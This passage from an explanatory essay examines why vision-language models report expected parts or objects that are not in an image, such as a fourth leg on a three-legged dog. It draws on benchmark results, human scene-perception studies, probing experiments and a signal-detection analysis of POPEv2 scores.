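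Neither closed model was its maker's strongest, and the main results are for models with reasoning off. Alzahrani and colleagues ran four models with reasoning on, but only once each, and all four were open. An earlier paper, *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), helps fill this gap. It tested five leading models of the time, three of which used reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

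The altered pictures included animals with one extra leg, an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and modified flags and chessboards. All five models correctly identified the unaltered subjects and their usual numbers of parts. On the altered pictures, average accuracy was 17 per cent, and 76 per cent of all answers matched the expected wrong one. Accuracy was only 2 per cent for animals' legs. The reasoning models counted the pieces on altered chessboards much better than the others did, but their overall averages were only slightly higher.

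The 17 per cent isn't directly comparable with CounterCount's 49.5, because Vo and colleagues mostly made small changes, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog, and didn't offer a short list of numbers to choose from. People also found some of the questions difficult. With limited time, they scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, still well above the models.

On the questions for which Vo and colleagues measured reasoning length, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the models' reasoning got longer, then fell as it got longer still. When o4-mini had tools to crop and enlarge pictures, it used them on only 30 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 2 points. Vo and colleagues also describe GPT-5 and Grok-4 as similarly poor. No published scores on either test could be found for the strongest models of 2026, so it's unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

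Nearly all the photorealistic pictures in these tests came from image generators, which have biases of their own. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) accepted 89 per cent of its generated pictures with a changed colour but only 36 per cent of those with a changed number. Human checking removes the failures, but the remaining pictures may be unusual in other ways. Photographs of real anomalies, like the spotless calf, would be a better test but are much harder to collect in matching pairs.

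### A false leg and a false giraffe

A model that reports a fourth leg on a three-legged dog has correctly recognised a dog and added a wrong detail that is true of nearly all dogs. Reporting a dog where there is only a stick is a different error, because there is no dog to recognise and something else in the picture must have suggested one.

A model might therefore never report a giraffe in an empty field but still describe every giraffe as spotted. CounterCount and the tests by Vo and colleagues measure errors about parts, while CHAIR and POPE measure false reports of whole objects. The extra chairs and umbrella in Shane's test are closer to the giraffe bias than the missing spots are.

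Both kinds of error can come from expectation, though at different levels. Recognising a dog can lead a model to answer that it has four legs, just as recognising a savannah can lead it to report a giraffe. Vo and colleagues found some evidence that surroundings also affect errors about an object's parts. When they removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17 to 38 per cent, and the share of answers that were wrong in the expected way fell from 76 to 35 per cent. About half of that drop turned into correct answers and the rest into other mistakes. For logos, the "background" included the car or shoe, so this isn't only an effect of scenery.

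A model can also miss an object because it doesn't fit the scene. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects that don't fit the scene or have an unusual form. All ten models tested did worse on these questions than on questions about ordinary objects. But the researchers chose objects that CLIP-type models had trouble matching to the image, so the questions were likely to be hard for other vision models too.

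### People also rely on expectation

People's perception of scenes also depends on what they expect. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, gave people an object's name and then showed them a line drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds. A mark then indicated one place in the drawing, and people had to say whether the object had been there. In some drawings, the object floated in the air, was the wrong size or appeared in an unlikely setting, such as a fire hydrant in a kitchen. People were slower and made more mistakes about these objects.

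Expectation may not have changed what people saw. In *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?*, Hollingworth and Henderson (1998) argued that people may simply be more willing to say they saw an object when it suits the scene. When they corrected for this tendency, the advantage for expected objects disappeared.

Expectation can also make people report things that were not there. In *Role of Schemata in Memory for Places*, Brewer and Treyens (1981) had people wait briefly in a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked what the office had contained. Of the 30 people who wrote down their answers, nine listed books, although there were none. This mistake is similar to a model reporting giraffes in a picture of an empty savannah.

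These people were reporting from memory, however, and those in the 1982 experiment had seen the scene for less than a fifth of a second. A vision-language model has the whole image available when it answers. People also rely on expectation, as their similar errors show, but they usually stop making those errors when they can look at the scene properly.

### Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

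Whether these errors count against a model's understanding of a scene depends on what understanding requires. A modest requirement is that the model combine prior knowledge with what is visible, and rely on clear visible evidence when the two conflict. People meet this requirement when they look at a picture of a five-headed giraffe. They find it striking because they know giraffes have one head, but they can still count all five.

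One reason to think models don't understand scenes as people do is that they improve little when given help. Warnings, reasoning and blurring each improved results on CounterCount by only about 4 points. Vo and colleagues also found that telling models to double-check, or showing them examples of altered pictures, made little or no difference. A person who missed a dog's fifth leg would probably find it when told to look again. On this view, the models learned which things go together but not how they are arranged in a particular scene.

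The scores models give to absent objects further support this. In the POPEv2 study, Li and colleagues examined the scores a model gave to object names while captioning a photograph of a remote control, a bed and a person. "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than other absent objects, apparently because they often appear with remote controls. That association is useful knowledge about living rooms in general, but it does not show whether the room in the photograph has a television.

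The opposing view is that models register the relevant evidence but give it too little weight. Models averaged 49.5 per cent on CounterCount, about twice what random choice among four answers would give. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two open models gave 35 and 20 per cent more attention to the patches showing the counted parts when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. Directing more attention to those patches corrected some answers without adding anything to the picture.

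More direct evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal features to find out what information the features contain. Li and colleagues trained probes on features from LLaVA-1.5-7B to detect dogs in ordinary photographs, then tested them on 177 photographs with the dog covered. The probes were right about 95 per cent of the time, even with features from the last layer, while the model's own answers were right 81 per cent of the time. Vo and colleagues similarly report that a probe on image features identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy, although the models they tested almost always got the number wrong.

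A probe shows that a simple classifier can extract certain information from a model. It doesn't show that the model has learned to use that information, since the researchers trained the probe specifically to extract it. The dog result also covers only one kind of object and one model.

The information may also become less accessible as it moves through the model. Saini and colleagues trained probes for all 80 COCO categories and found that objects were harder to detect from the image features in the middle and later layers. They attribute this to training, which helps image and text features work together by pushing the image features towards directions that are common in text and that obscure visual detail.

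They tested the idea by finding the directions in which the features of captions vary most and removing them from the image features. If v is the list of features for a patch of the image, m is the average for text, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the directions to remove, the new list is

v′ = v − Σᵢ [(v − m) · kᵢ] kᵢ

For example, if m is (0, 0) and the only direction to remove is (1, 0), a patch with features (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). Removing directions this way in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 35 to 30 per cent. The captions still mentioned as many of the objects that were present, so the model wasn't just naming fewer objects of every kind. Probes also detected objects more accurately after the change.

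This supports the view that models have evidence they don't use well, because removing part of the features can't have added information about the picture. But the improvement was small, and most false reports remained. Both explanations may be partly right. If a model reliably encodes a dog's five legs but consistently answers "four", it has visual information about the dog and still fails the modest requirement for understanding.

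### Tests that could separate the explanations

A good test should distinguish between a model that can't tell whether an object is there and one that is too ready to say "yes". Psychologists do this with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of "yes" answers when the object is present and F the share when it is absent. Two numbers then summarise the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

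The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the answers better distinguish objects that are present from those that are absent. The value of c is negative when the answers lean towards "yes" and positive when they lean towards "no".

POPEv2's published scores are enough to calculate both. The table includes a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B given extra training that Li and colleagues designed to reduce false reports. The training changed only the model's last step, which turns features into words.

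| Model | "Yes", object visible | "Yes", object covered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95% | 51% | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, extra training | 82% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 95% | 36% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88% | 6% | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The extra training raised LLaVA's accuracy on covered objects from 49 to 84 per cent, mostly by making the model less ready to say "yes". The model also missed more visible objects, and d′ rose only from 1.7 to 1.9. Retraining the last step was enough to correct the bias, which fits the idea that the model had been using evidence in a biased way. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because even without it LLaVA separated the two kinds of picture less well than the small Qwen model did.

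The same calculation could test for a giraffe bias. Researchers would need four sets of pictures: savannahs and kitchens, each with and without a giraffe. If a savannah mainly makes a model more likely to answer "yes", whether or not a giraffe is there, c will be lower for savannahs than for kitchens while d′ stays about the same. If d′ is also much lower for savannahs, the model has trouble telling whether a giraffe is there. People could take the same test at several viewing times, from 150 milliseconds to several seconds. If a model's errors matched people's at the shortest times and didn't decrease with more reasoning, the model would resemble a person who sees each picture only briefly.

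Probes would be more informative if researchers also changed the features being probed. Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's features that indicates five legs rather than four. If the model uses that direction, strengthening it should change the model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the probe has found information that the model does not use.

Finally, researchers could ask several questions that depend on the same fact. After showing a model a chair with a missing leg, they could ask how many legs it has, whether it would stand up on its own, and where a carpenter should attach a new one. If the model answers "four" but correctly predicts that the chair will fall over, it has detected the missing leg and fails only when asked to count. If it gets all three questions wrong, it is much more likely to have overlooked the missing leg altogether.
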